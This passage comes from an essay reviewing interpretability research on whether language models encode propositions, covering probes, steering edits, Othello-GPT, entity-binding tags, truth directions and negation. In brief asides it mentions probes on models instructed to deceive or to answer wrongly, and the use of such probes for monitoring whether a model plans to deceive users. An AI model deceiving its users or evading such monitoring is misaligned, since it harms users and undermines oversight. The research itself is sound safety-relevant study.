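A successful edit along a "truth" direction doesn't establish that the direction represents truth. The researchers found the direction in the last row of the table by comparing likely and unlikely continuations of text, without using truth labels, yet editing along it still made the smaller model treat many false statements as true. Likelihood and truth may have similar directions, or making a statement seem likely may be another way to make the model accept it.

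*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* describes a similar case. An argument can be valid even if its conclusion is absurd, but models, like people, tend to confuse validity with plausibility. The paper found that the directions for the two properties were closely aligned, and that steering along either one changed the model's judgements about the other. Models whose directions were more closely aligned confused the properties more in their answers. If nobody can change one property without changing the other, Harding would say that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. But the researchers constructed directions that separated the two, and using them improved the models' reasoning.

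The effect of steering, like that of swapping, depends on the layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. Probes were informative from the first layer to layer 15, but steering had its largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, probes succeeded only in certain layers, and steering along a single direction had no effect.

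### Information that doesn't reach the answer

In these examples, probes and edits give different results about where a network uses information. Sometimes the information doesn't seem to affect the output at all. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to nearly every question about certain short chains of logical relations. Linear probes on the model's activations still distinguished the questions whose correct answer was "yes", with an AUC of 1.00 on the original questions and 0.92 to 1.00 on logically equivalent versions.

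One explanation is that the model works out the answer and then fails to use it. Another is that the probe relies on a feature of the questions that happens to correlate with the right answer. When the model had answered an original question and its equivalent differently, the researchers also copied activations from late layers of the original run into the run on the equivalent. This often restored the original answer, but they warn that it doesn't rule out errors at earlier layers. The study used small datasets and one family of models.

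*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a case where the second kind of explanation was correct. Probes at layer 32 of a language model distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy, but only because the prompts for each kind had a different format. The model's behaviour didn't vary with the kind of reasoning, and edits showed no link between the activations the probes had separated and how the model reasoned.

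*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports an even sharper contrast in Llama-3.2-1B. Removing features that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's output changed none of the model's top predictions. Removing features that contributed only to the output changed all of them and left the probe's score nearly the same. The researchers had sorted the features by what they contributed to and set aside those that contributed to both, which makes these results less surprising. The results confirm that the sorting worked and that a probe can draw on parts of the network that the model's answer doesn't depend on, but they don't show that the model ignores the concept.

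A probe's weights may not show which features the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with a well-known truth probe in a model that had been told to be truthful or to deceive. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily those that drove the model's behaviour. Adding information about when each feature was active identified many more of the features that did, but the researchers still needed edits to confirm them.

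These cases make it unreasonable to assume, without testing, that a network uses what a probe decodes. But they don't show that networks usually ignore this information. Researchers often chose the cases because they expected the network not to use it, and the edits to Othello-GPT show that a network can use what a probe decodes.

### Does Othello-GPT follow many local rules?

Even when an edit succeeds, accounts differ on what the network does with the information. A 2024 analysis, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, holds that Othello-GPT works out the board using many neurons that each apply a narrow rule, rather than a general procedure. One rule is that B4 is empty if its token doesn't appear before the token for A4. A rule like this covers one square in one kind of situation, so the network needs a great many.

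*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* supports part of this account. It found that short decision trees, which test a few features of the board, could accurately describe about half of the neurons in one layer. The researchers also took some patterns of discs that make a move legal and, for each one, switched off the neurons that detected it. This harmed the network's predictions of moves that relied on that pattern, and the harm was five to ten times as large as for moves that relied on other patterns.

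Local rules can depend on a representation of the board, since most of them need information about discs. For example, a neuron that detects when a diagonal move is legal has to respond to the discs on that diagonal. If it gets this information from the states that the probes decode, the network is using those states.

Rules that go straight from the list of moves to a prediction would be a real alternative. Editing D4 would not affect them, so the network's predictions would change only in part. This might help explain why edits sometimes left a newly legal move with less probability than the others, and why Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, correct predictions appeared in earlier layers than the correct board. Othello-GPT quite possibly uses its state for D4 in some predictions and a shortcut in others.

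### Different moves that lead to the same board

If a network tracks the board, it should treat two lists of moves alike when they lead to the same position. For example, the openings C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 both leave black discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and white discs on C6 and E4, with White to move, so the same continuations are legal after both.

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They checked whether a network accepts the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and different continuations after two lists that lead to different boards. A network could pass the usual test of predicting legal next moves and still fail this one, because two different boards can allow the same next moves and differ only in which moves are legal later.

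The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both parts of the test. The version trained on human games did badly, and when two openings led to the same board, it usually treated them differently. Yet the two networks looked similar on the existing measures. This is a good reason not to generalise from the random-play network, which has the best evidence from edits.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a later paper by Vafa and colleagues, reports less favourable results. The Othello networks that did not generalise to new tasks according to the state of the board tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as the same board. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often got discs wrong but produced a board with the right legal next moves.

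These results are consistent with the probes reading nearly every disc correctly. A probe learns from many examples, so it can find even a faint direction, while a network that learns a new task from a few examples will probably rely on the most prominent differences in its activations. Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move, so its most prominent differences are plausibly the ones that affect that move. The network can represent the colour of every disc, and use it to predict moves, without basing everything it later learns on the board.

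### Whether the board has to be coherent

A critic could argue that a collection of local rules and shortcuts doesn't represent a board, because a board is one object whose parts constrain one another. Someone who understands Othello knows, for instance, that the four centre squares are never empty and that no move removes a disc. A network that doesn't enforce such constraints may represent only unconnected facts.

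However, how a network arrives at a state is separate from what the state represents. A person who uses several crude rules of thumb to judge who is winning is still judging who is winning. Harding's conditions apply to one property at a time, so the state for D4 can meet them even if the network computes it with fifty unrelated rules and uses a shortcut for E6.

The critic has a better case against the stronger claim that the network represents *the board* as a whole. Li and colleagues' edits worked at least as well on boards that no legal game can reach. If the network represented only possible boards, one might have expected these edits to fail, or to change other discs so that the position became possible, but mostly neither happened. This makes the network look more like a set of fairly independent facts about squares than a model of a game with a history. However, the boards were impossible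 only because of the history they would require, and the network needs only the current discs to find the legal moves. A person shown an impossible position can also say which moves would be legal.

The network can therefore represent that the player to move has a disc on D4 without having a coherent representation of the board. But predicting how it will behave in new tasks that depend on the whole board does require a coherent representation, and the evidence from Vafa and colleagues on this is mixed.

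### What a successful edit adds

A successful edit shows that the network's predictions depend on the decoded state, which strengthens the case for calling that state true or false of the board. The case is strongest when researchers predict a specific new output, check that other decoded properties stay the same, and rule out related properties that would explain the change equally well.

The effects of these edits don't require the state to have parts. If Othello-GPT had only the 192 unrelated features described earlier, turning off the feature for "D4 is theirs" and turning on the one for "D4 is mine" would change the predictions exactly as the real edits do. In a network with propositional structure, the states for "D4 is theirs" and "D4 is mine" would share a part for D4, and the states for "D4 is mine" and "E5 is mine" would share a part for "mine". Editing D4 alone would give the same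 result in both networks.

To test whether a network represents squares and colours as separate parts, researchers would have to reuse a part in a new combination. They could find the directions for 63 squares, use these to calculate what the direction for the remaining square should be if the parts were separate, and edit the network with it. If the edit worked, the network would be combining parts in a regular way. If it failed but an ordinary probe's direction for the same square worked, the network would have a usable state for that square that the proposed parts don't explain.

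## Whether decoded concepts are joined into propositions

Suppose a language model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Alice lives in Peru." Probes on its activations might detect *Greg*, *Alice*, *Italy* and *Peru*, but they would detect the same four concepts if the text said that Greg lives in Peru and Alice in Italy. A list of decoded concepts therefore doesn't specify who lives where. If n people each live in a different one of n countries, the list is consistent with n! pairings, which is 24 for four people and more than three million for ten.

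The model can usually say where Greg lives, so it must have the information in some form. It could represent this as a proposition, or it could have an unrelated state for every pairing of a person with a country. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) asks more generally whether networks have any structure beyond a "bag of features", since most computer programs use data structures far more complex than sets.

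### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, looked for the mechanism that joins concepts in the Llama and Pythia model families. In their main task, a text might say that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model must then name the city Bob lives in.

The vector at "Thailand" seems to carry the country and something that links it to whichever name belongs to the same pair. The simplest design would instead be to copy Bob's name into that vector. (The model can't copy the country into the vector at "Bob", because each token can draw only on earlier ones.) To test whether the name is copied, the researchers ran a 30-billion-parameter Llama model on a second text about other people and countries, and transplanted single vectors from it into the first. Suppose the second text is about Carol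 and Ghana, and the vector for "Ghana" replaces the one for "Thailand". If that vector contained Carol's name, it shouldn't help the model answer a question about Bob. But the model treated the transplanted country as Bob's.

Feng and Steinhardt's explanation is that the model adds a tag to each vector, and that names and countries in the same pair get matching tags:

activation = vector for the word + tag for the pair

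Here is a made-up example with three units:

| Word | Vector for the word | Tag | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | (3, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (3, 1, 1) |
| Italy | (1, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 4, 1) |
| Alice | (2, 5, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (2, 5, −1) |
| Peru | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 0, −1) | (4, 2, −1) |

The product of the third entries is 1 for Greg and Italy, which match, and −1 for Greg and Peru, which don't. Subtracting 2 from Greg's third entry and adding 2 to Alice's would swap their tags, and Greg would then match Peru.

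Nobody can observe the tags directly, so the researchers estimated the difference between them. They averaged the vectors for the first name and for the second name over many texts with different names, then subtracted one average from the other so that the names' own contributions cancelled out. They did the same for the countries. They then used these differences to swap the tags, and scored the model's answers against the original text.

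| Edit | Question about the first person (%) | Question about the second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98 | 100 |

The most convincing result came from exchanging both, because the second edit restored the original answers. If each edit simply damaged the model, two edits should have done more damage than one.

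The tags are also fairly general. Moving the vectors to other positions in the text hardly changed the answers, so a tag isn't just a word's position. In texts with three pairs, where guessing would be right 33% of the time, the model was right 88% of the time with tags taken from other texts about capitals, 80% with tags from texts about fruit and 71% with tags from texts about coloured shapes. With tags from short biographies, it was right only 47% of the time. Every sufficiently large model in the two families used tags, though Feng and Steinhardt also found one question-answering task on which the model used a different, more direct method.

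Adding tags works only because each word has its own vector. In the example, the four activations add up to (10, 12, 0). The sum would be the same if Greg had Peru's tag and Alice had Italy's, so a model that pooled the activations in one vector would lose the information about who lives where. Tensor products avoid this problem because they multiply each part by its role before adding.

This may help explain a result in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026). Its texts describe seven boxes holding up to three objects each, and operations that change their contents. Probes on the last token's residual stream in Llama-3.1-70B found no consistent record of what all the boxes contained. The model may leave such facts spread across the text and combine them only when a question requires it.

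The edits show that the tags affect how the model later combines the words, and this is what matters for whether it stores a proposition. A sceptic could say that a model like this stores only the ingredients of a proposition. But the words of a written sentence also just sit on the page until somebody reads them, and we still say that the sentence expresses a proposition.

### Probes that assemble propositions

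Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the tags to build a probe that outputs whole propositions. This probe has to recover from the activations which concepts are joined, whereas in the earlier work on chests and keys, Li, Nye and Andreas gave the probe a sentence that already joined them, such as "the key is in the chest".

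The researchers used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 tuned to follow instructions, and texts about two people who each have a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method works as follows:

1. They train four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for every item on its list, such as Italy. At each token, it chooses the item whose direction best matches the activation, or "none" if no match is good enough.
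2. To find where the tags are, they first erase them, by moving the two names' tags to their midpoint and doing the same for the two countries. The model can then only guess between the countries. They push the names apart along a direction x and the countries apart along a direction y, and measure the average probability F(x, y) of the correct answers. This should rise only if x and y work as matching tags. The second derivatives of F form a matrix that records which directions match, and the researchers keep its 50 strongest dimensions out of 5,120.
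3. They measure how similar any two activations are within these 50 dimensions, giving the stronger dimensions more weight.
4. For every country the probes have found, they choose the name with the most similar activation. If "Italy" is most similar to "Greg", the output is *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*. They treat occupations and foods in the same way.

They trained the probes on texts made from simple templates and tested them on short stories that GPT-3.5 wrote from the same kinds of facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each fact. The table gives the percentage of texts with all six propositions right, followed by the average overlap between the decoded and the correct propositions (the number on both lists divided by the number on at least one).

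| Text | Probe | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97%, 0.99 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Stories | 55%, 0.90 | 93%, 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26%, 0.78 | 40%, 0.78 |
| Templates, after "Always answer the opposite." | 98%, 0.99 | 7%, 0.49 |
| Stories, after the same instruction | 55%, 0.90 | 4%, 0.48 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9%, 0.68 | 0%, 0.00 |

When the researchers replaced the 50 dimensions with 50 random ones, the overlap on the templates fell to 0.33. Getting three propositions right and three wrong gives this score, because the two lists then share three of their nine distinct propositions. The probes for single concepts still worked, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.33 comes from the step that joins concepts into propositions.

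The results for the misleading instruction are less impressive than they look, because the text still states who lives where. Any decoder that recovers what the text states would stay accurate, whatever the model then does with that information. These tests do rule out the possibility that the probe was only detecting the answer the model was about to give.

A test of gender bias might reveal a mistake in the joining itself. The texts gave the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs, such as a female CEO and a male nurse. Both the model's answers and the probe were more accurate when the text fitted the stereotype, though the probe was much less biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that the bias partly affects how the model joins the words. If so, the model sometimes represents a false proposition about the text, which matters because representation requires the possibility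 of error. But the probe's measure of similarity might also reflect the ordinary association between "CEO" and "male", in which case the mistake would be in the probe.

The method covers only a short list of names, countries, jobs and foods, and with three people it doesn't clearly separate the second from the third. It also doesn't decode the relation. It outputs *LivesIn* whenever the attribute is a country, so if a story said that Greg hated Italy, the output would presumably still be *LivesIn(Greg, Italy)*.

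### What the joining code is

Matching tags may join a name to a country. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that such tags mostly record order of mention. Their texts put seven objects in seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and end with a question that names a box. They found that in the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the activations for the box names in the question lie along a direction that runs from the first box mentioned to the last.

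Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the model's answer about the box's contents. In one example with six steps of increasing size, the correct answers were stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. The model output all of them except coat, where it repeated map. Adding filler words at the start of the text shifted every later word's position without changing the order of the boxes, and the activations' position along the direction had almost no correlation with the amount of filler.

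They also rewrote the texts so that the objects and boxes were unrelated, for example by saying that a bell and Box F were scattered around. The code for order remained, and the correlation between the objects' positions on it and the boxes' positions was only slightly weaker. This is a problem for the claim that matching codes amount to a proposition. If "the bell is in Box F" and "the bell and Box F are scattered around" produce nearly the same match, something else has to record that the bell is in the box.

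The same researchers addressed relations directly in a later paper. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used texts that state several relations for each person. For instance, a text might say that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and that Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. These facts fit in a grid:

| | First relation (origin) | Second relation (home) |
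|---|---|---|
| First person (Sean) | Phoenix | Perm |
| Second person (Jose) | Austin | Berlin |

The researchers trained a regression to predict the row and column of each city from its activation in a middle layer of Llama3-8B-Instruct. Two to five dimensions were enough for nearly perfect predictions. When they plotted the activations in two of these dimensions, the cities formed a rough grid, with one direction for people and another for relations. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

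They then gave the model the hint that Sean goes with Perm and asked what goes with Jose. The question doesn't mention living anywhere, so the model has to work out which relation is meant. The researchers moved the activation for "Berlin" around the plane and measured how strongly the model favoured "Berlin". The preference was strongest when the activation was in the cell for the second person and second relation, and faded smoothly outside that cell. Shifting the activation for the city in the hint from one column to the next moved the model's preference towards the answer in the next column. Disturbing the activations in random dimensions had little or no effect.

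The relation's position in the grid mainly reflects the order in which the text introduced the relations, and being the second relation is not the same as the concept of living somewhere. But the code also reflects meaning to some extent. When a text described jobs that someone held and jobs that the person hated, the activations for the held jobs resembled one another in these dimensions, and so did those for the hated jobs, which a code for order alone would not produce.

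| Account | What joins a name and an attribute | What marks the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and Steinhardt | matching tags | nothing |
| Feng and colleagues | similarity in 50 dimensions | the kind of attribute, such as a country |
| Dai and colleagues, 2024 | similar positions on a direction for order | nothing |
| Dai and colleagues, 2026 | the row of a grid | the column, which reflects order and partly meaning |

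These accounts may describe much the same code. In a text that gives each person one attribute, a tag for the second pair is equivalent to a code for "mentioned second", and Feng and colleagues found that their 50 dimensions partly reflect order. The grid adds a dimension that can be found only in texts with several relations. The grid also seems to make a better probe. On the test with CEOs and nurses, it was right 95% of the time when the text fitted the stereotype and 94% when it didn't. The 2026 experiments used newer models, but the one-point gap makes it more likely that some of the bias in the earlier results came from the probe.

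Models don't rely on order alone. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on ten tasks. It found that position worked well for facts near the beginning or end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. The models combined position with two other mechanisms, one that finds the answer through the word paired with it and one that uses a direct pointer to the answer.

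There is good evidence that some language models have reusable parts for people, places and things, and a definite way of joining them. The evidence for a reusable part that stands for the relation is weaker. It also comes almost entirely from short, artificial texts. Dai and colleagues tested their grid on real documents and could identify it when the passages resembled the training passages. They leave open what determines which words get a place in the grid.

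### An earlier negative result

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022), the best-known attempt to test networks against Fodor's theory of concepts, reached a less favourable conclusion. It studied networks that sort images of simple shapes into 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined a shape, a layout and a type of edge. A "dax", for example, had ovals in a horizontal row with clean edges.

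The networks passed three of the four tests:

- They gave almost all images the right label, and mostly kept doing so when only the relevant features changed.
- Probes for a feature such as *vertical* still worked on combinations of features they had not been trained on, though less well if they had seen *vertical* in only one class.
- Deleting one feature from the activations mostly left the others decodable.

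In the remaining test, the researchers deleted a feature and checked the label. Without information about layout, a network should no longer be able to tell a dax from a "slup", which differs only in its layout. All five networks still did so far better than chance, so the labels apparently didn't depend on what the probes had found.

One explanation Lovering and Pavlick consider is that the networks also have a separate state for each whole combination, and use only that state to choose the label. The networks would then have the unstructured design, plus a representation of the parts that can be decoded but isn't used to choose the label. Another explanation is that the deletion didn't work. They removed only the most prominent direction for each feature, and when they removed more, the networks got worse at everything. The labels also came from linear classifiers that the researchers had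 trained on the networks' output. Two linear classifiers can read the same information from different directions, so the result may be weak evidence about how the network itself uses its parts.

The work on tags resolves some of these doubts for language models. Swapping tags makes the model give a specific new answer rather than just a worse one. The tags also concern who goes with what, whereas ovals, horizontal rows and clean edges only have to occur together. But nobody has refuted the original result, since the newer experiments used different networks and tasks. Repeating the image experiment with swaps instead of deletions would be a more direct check.

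### A list of words without roles

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method that finds concepts nobody has labelled in advance, but gives them as a list. The list contains the words that a given activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

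To build the lens for one layer, the researchers make a small change to an activation h in that layer and calculate how the final layer changes, at the same token and at all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian. They average it over many positions in a thousand texts to get a matrix J. The lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

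where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activations into predictions, norm adjusts the size of the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one context.

Each word has its own direction, and usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. An activation's J-space component is the part that a small number of these directions can account for. It never makes up more than 10% of the variation in activations, but it has large effects on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer, and swapping the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby" made the model name rugby. The researchers also split the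 model's representations of various concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the outside part.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) asks whether the J-space records who does what to whom. It reports that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens gives a set of concepts without this structure, and that they leave open whether the concepts are bound into roles. This matters for monitoring AI systems, because a list of concepts alone doesn't show whether the model plans to deceive the user or the user plans to deceive the model.

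Dawlah and colleagues used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, and varied separately who acts and who comes first. They then asked the model who had treated someone, and calculated log(P(doctor) / P(other person)), which is positive if the model favours the doctor. One set of sentences gave these results:

| Sentence | Log-odds for the doctor |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
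| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The model was right in all four cases, so it didn't just choose whoever came first. The researchers then trained linear probes to decode the roles from activations at the end of the sentence. They compared probes on the J-space component with probes on the full residual stream, the stream without that component, and an equally small random set of dimensions. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

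| Source | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Stream without J-space component | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random dimensions | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| J-space component | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

So the activations contain information about roles, but the part that the lens displays contains almost none of it. On this evidence, the "bag of concepts" reflects the method, so someone who saw only the lens's list might wrongly conclude that the model had no more structure than the list.

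The high scores for the residual stream don't show that the model has a general representation of *the one who acts*, because the probes were tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. A probe that had learned two unrelated patterns, one for the doctor treating the nurse and one for the nurse treating the doctor, would score just as well. Finding a representation shared across pairs requires training the probe on some pairs and testing it on another. In this test, the full residual stream scored only 28% at the end of the sentence, well below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to their probing setup, since it affected every source. At the word for the person, the full stream scored slightly above chance (59% to 64%), but random dimensions reached 58% to 71%. These models may have a general code for roles, but this experiment gives little support for it.

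The edits are also hard to interpret. Pushing activations along a direction for "the doctor acts" made "doctor" a more likely answer whether the doctor had treated the lawyer or the lawyer had treated the doctor. The push therefore seems to have changed the model's answer without changing its representation of who acted. On the measure meant to separate these two effects, it had no more effect than a push for a person who wasn't in the sentence. This would be good evidence that the direction has nothing to do with joining concepts if the edits were known to be strong enough. To check, the researchers tried to swap one person for another using the lens's directions. The check failed on all three models because the relevant probability changed by at most 0.0048, and they had required a change of at least 0.05.

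At least one model seems to need something in the J-space to keep track of roles, even though a probe can't decode the roles from there. When the researchers deleted the ten most active lens directions at the word for the person, Gemma-3-27B-IT's accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, while its accuracy on comparison questions, which asked which person fitted a description, stayed at 92%. Deleting random dimensions had almost no effect. The researchers found no such drop in Qwen3.6-27B. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but the model also got worse at the comparison questions, so that result is unclear. Perhaps the directions help to identify the people, and other parts of the activation record what each of them did.

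### Do the Othello directions have parts?

One can compare the directions that the probes find for Othello's 64 squares to see whether the direction for *the player to move has a disc on D4* shares any part with the direction for *the player to move has a disc on E5*.

Simple addition, which works for the names and countries, can't be the whole answer here. The probes read all 64 squares from a single vector, the one at the last move. Suppose the direction for a disc were just the sum of a part for the square and a part for its colour. A board with "mine" on D4 and "theirs" on E5 would then contribute

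(D4 + mine) + (E5 + theirs)

which is the same sum as for "theirs" on D4 and "mine" on E5. The vector would record which squares were occupied and how many discs each player had, but no probe could decode which discs were whose. Since linear probes do this almost perfectly, any parts must combine in another way, such as by a tensor product.

A tensor product makes a prediction that one can check. The dot product of two such products is the product of the dot products of their parts:

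(D4 ⊗ colour) · (D5 ⊗ colour) = (D4 · D5) × (colour · colour)

Each square has one direction for "mine" against "theirs" and another for "occupied" against "empty". If both contrasts combine with the same part for the square, and the network doesn't distort the angles, then the directions for D4 and D5, scaled to the same length, should be equally similar on both contrasts. If their similarity is 0.3 on one, it should be about 0.3 on the other. This can be tested on 2,016 pairs of squares. If the part for a square itself consists of a row and a column, the similarity of D4 and E5 should also equal the similarity of rows D and E times that of columns 4 and 5. If the directions were just a list of unrelated features, there would be no reason to expect either pattern.

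The test needs a control because neighbouring squares tend to fill up together and hold discs of the same colour. Probes could pick up these correlations and produce similar patterns without any shared parts. Researchers would have to calculate how much similarity to expect from the correlations alone, and check whether the directions match the tensor product more closely than that.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, the 2026 paper mentioned earlier, reports a test of this general kind and finds that the directions for the 64 squares have structure in common. The more the probe restricts what it can fit, the more this result supports separate parts for squares and colours. A tensor product with a separate dimension for every square can reproduce any set of directions, including 64 unrelated ones. A good fit is much better evidence if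 the probe has fewer than 64 dimensions for the squares, or if it predicts combinations of square and colour that the researchers left out when fitting it.

Comparing directions could not settle the question if all the directions were at right angles. Every similarity would then be zero, as both a tensor product with perpendicular parts and a list of unrelated features would predict. The directions for the other 63 squares would give no clue to the direction for D4, so an edit with a calculated direction would fail even if the network treated squares and colours separately. One would instead have to test whether the network *processes* all the squares in the same way. For example, every "mine" becomes "theirs" when a turn passes, and a network with a separate part for colour could make this change to the whole board at once. When Baldwin edited whose turn it was, the later layers rebuilt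 most of the board with the colours exchanged, which is some evidence that something like this happens. But 64 separate mechanisms that each respond to the turn would produce the same result. To rule them out, one would have to find the components that do the rebuilding and see whether the same ones handle every square.

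## Whether probes find truth, negation and belief

A model can join *Greg* to *Italy* without believing that Greg lives there, since it must join the same concepts to understand "Greg doesn't live in Italy" or "Suppose Greg lived in Italy". If its states represent propositions that it believes, some of them should differ between true and false statements, change correctly when a statement is negated, and affect what the model does next. Researchers have mostly looked for such states by training probes on whole statements labelled true or false.

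### A direction for truth

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark wrote sets of short statements, each set with a single topic and template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Other sets compare two numbers or translate a Spanish word, and some negate these statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". They chose statements that their Llama-2 models were very likely to understand, so that a probe would not fail just because a model lacked the relevant knowledge.

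To decide where to probe, they gave a model some statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing activations at the city's name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt changed the model's verdict. The name probably carries the city, and the end of the prompt carries the answer. They therefore probed the end of the statement, as the most likely place for information about its truth.

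Their preferred probe, like their steering experiments, uses the difference of averages. An invented example with two units shows its advantage over logistic regression. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activations and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while large cities add (2, 2) and small ones add (−2, −2).

| | Large city | Small city |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| False | (1, 2) | (−3, −2) |

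The averages for true and false statements are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0). Adding it to the false statement at (1, 2) gives (3, 2), which is what a true statement about a large city produces. Logistic regression would find the direction (1, −1), because the first unit minus the second is 1 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. This direction separates all four statements correctly, whereas (2, 0) gets two of them wrong. But adding (1, −1) to (1, 2) gives (2, 1), which no statement produces. This may be why edits along the logistic regression direction had so little effect on the smaller Llama-2 model.

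A truth probe is more interesting if it also works on a topic it was not trained on. Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* compares the published results with baselines from classifiers trained only on the wording of the probes' training statements. All scores are accuracies, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
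| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

A probe trained on number comparisons correctly classifies nearly all statements about Spanish translations as true or false. This is impressive because the wording of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" doesn't help to decide whether "nariz" means "giraffe". Testing the probe on new number comparisons would have been much less informative, because 97% to 99% of those can be classified correctly from their wording alone.

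The results in the bottom two rows are very different. A classifier that has learned to label statements "true" when the first number is high will be wrong every time "smaller" replaces "larger", and the 13B model's probe was wrong almost as often. The larger model's probe did worse than guessing on negated statements about cities, even though these contain the same cities and countries as its training statements.

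### What "not" does to a truth probe

Some simple algebra shows how a probe can be reliably wrong about negations. Let t be 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and let p be 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it contains "not". Suppose the activations vary with truth along two perpendicular directions of length 1, g and q:

activation = a·t·g + b·t·p·q + everything else

The product tp is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both versions with Australia. It therefore indicates whether the city is in the country, regardless of negation. In affirmative statements p is always 1, so a probe trained only on those finds the direction a·g + b·q. Its score for a true negated statement is a² − b². If a is 1 and b is 2, the score is −3, and the probe classifies true negations as false. If a and b are equal, the score is 0, and the probe does no better than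 chance on negated statements. If a is 2 and b is 1, the score is 3, and the probe classifies true negations correctly.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all of these cases in different layers of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities and tested them on negations. The AUC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, so the probes almost always ranked false negations above true ones. By the middle layers, they ranked negations correctly. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that g accounted for the larger share. Marks and Tegmark found a similar change in the 13B Llama-2 model, where the directions for cities and negated cities were at first opposite, then perpendicular, and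 finally aligned.

This helps settle a disagreement about how many directions represent truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that two do, one that works for every statement and one that reverses under negation. They examined layer 12, and Poulis and colleagues argue that these two directions reflect a transition in the model's processing rather than a general fact about truth. The two-direction account still provides a useful method, which *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) applies to a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method calculates the difference between true and false statements separately for affirmatives and negations. Adding the two differences gives g, and subtracting one from the other gives q.

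Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early direction might represent close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". If so, the probe has found a relation between words rather than a representation of truth. But a probe needs as much information to get an AUC of 0 as to get an AUC of 1. The early layers might accurately represent the proposition *Paris is in France* before the model has applied the "not". On that interpretation, the state has propositional content, and the researchers mislabeled it by using the truth value of the whole sentence.

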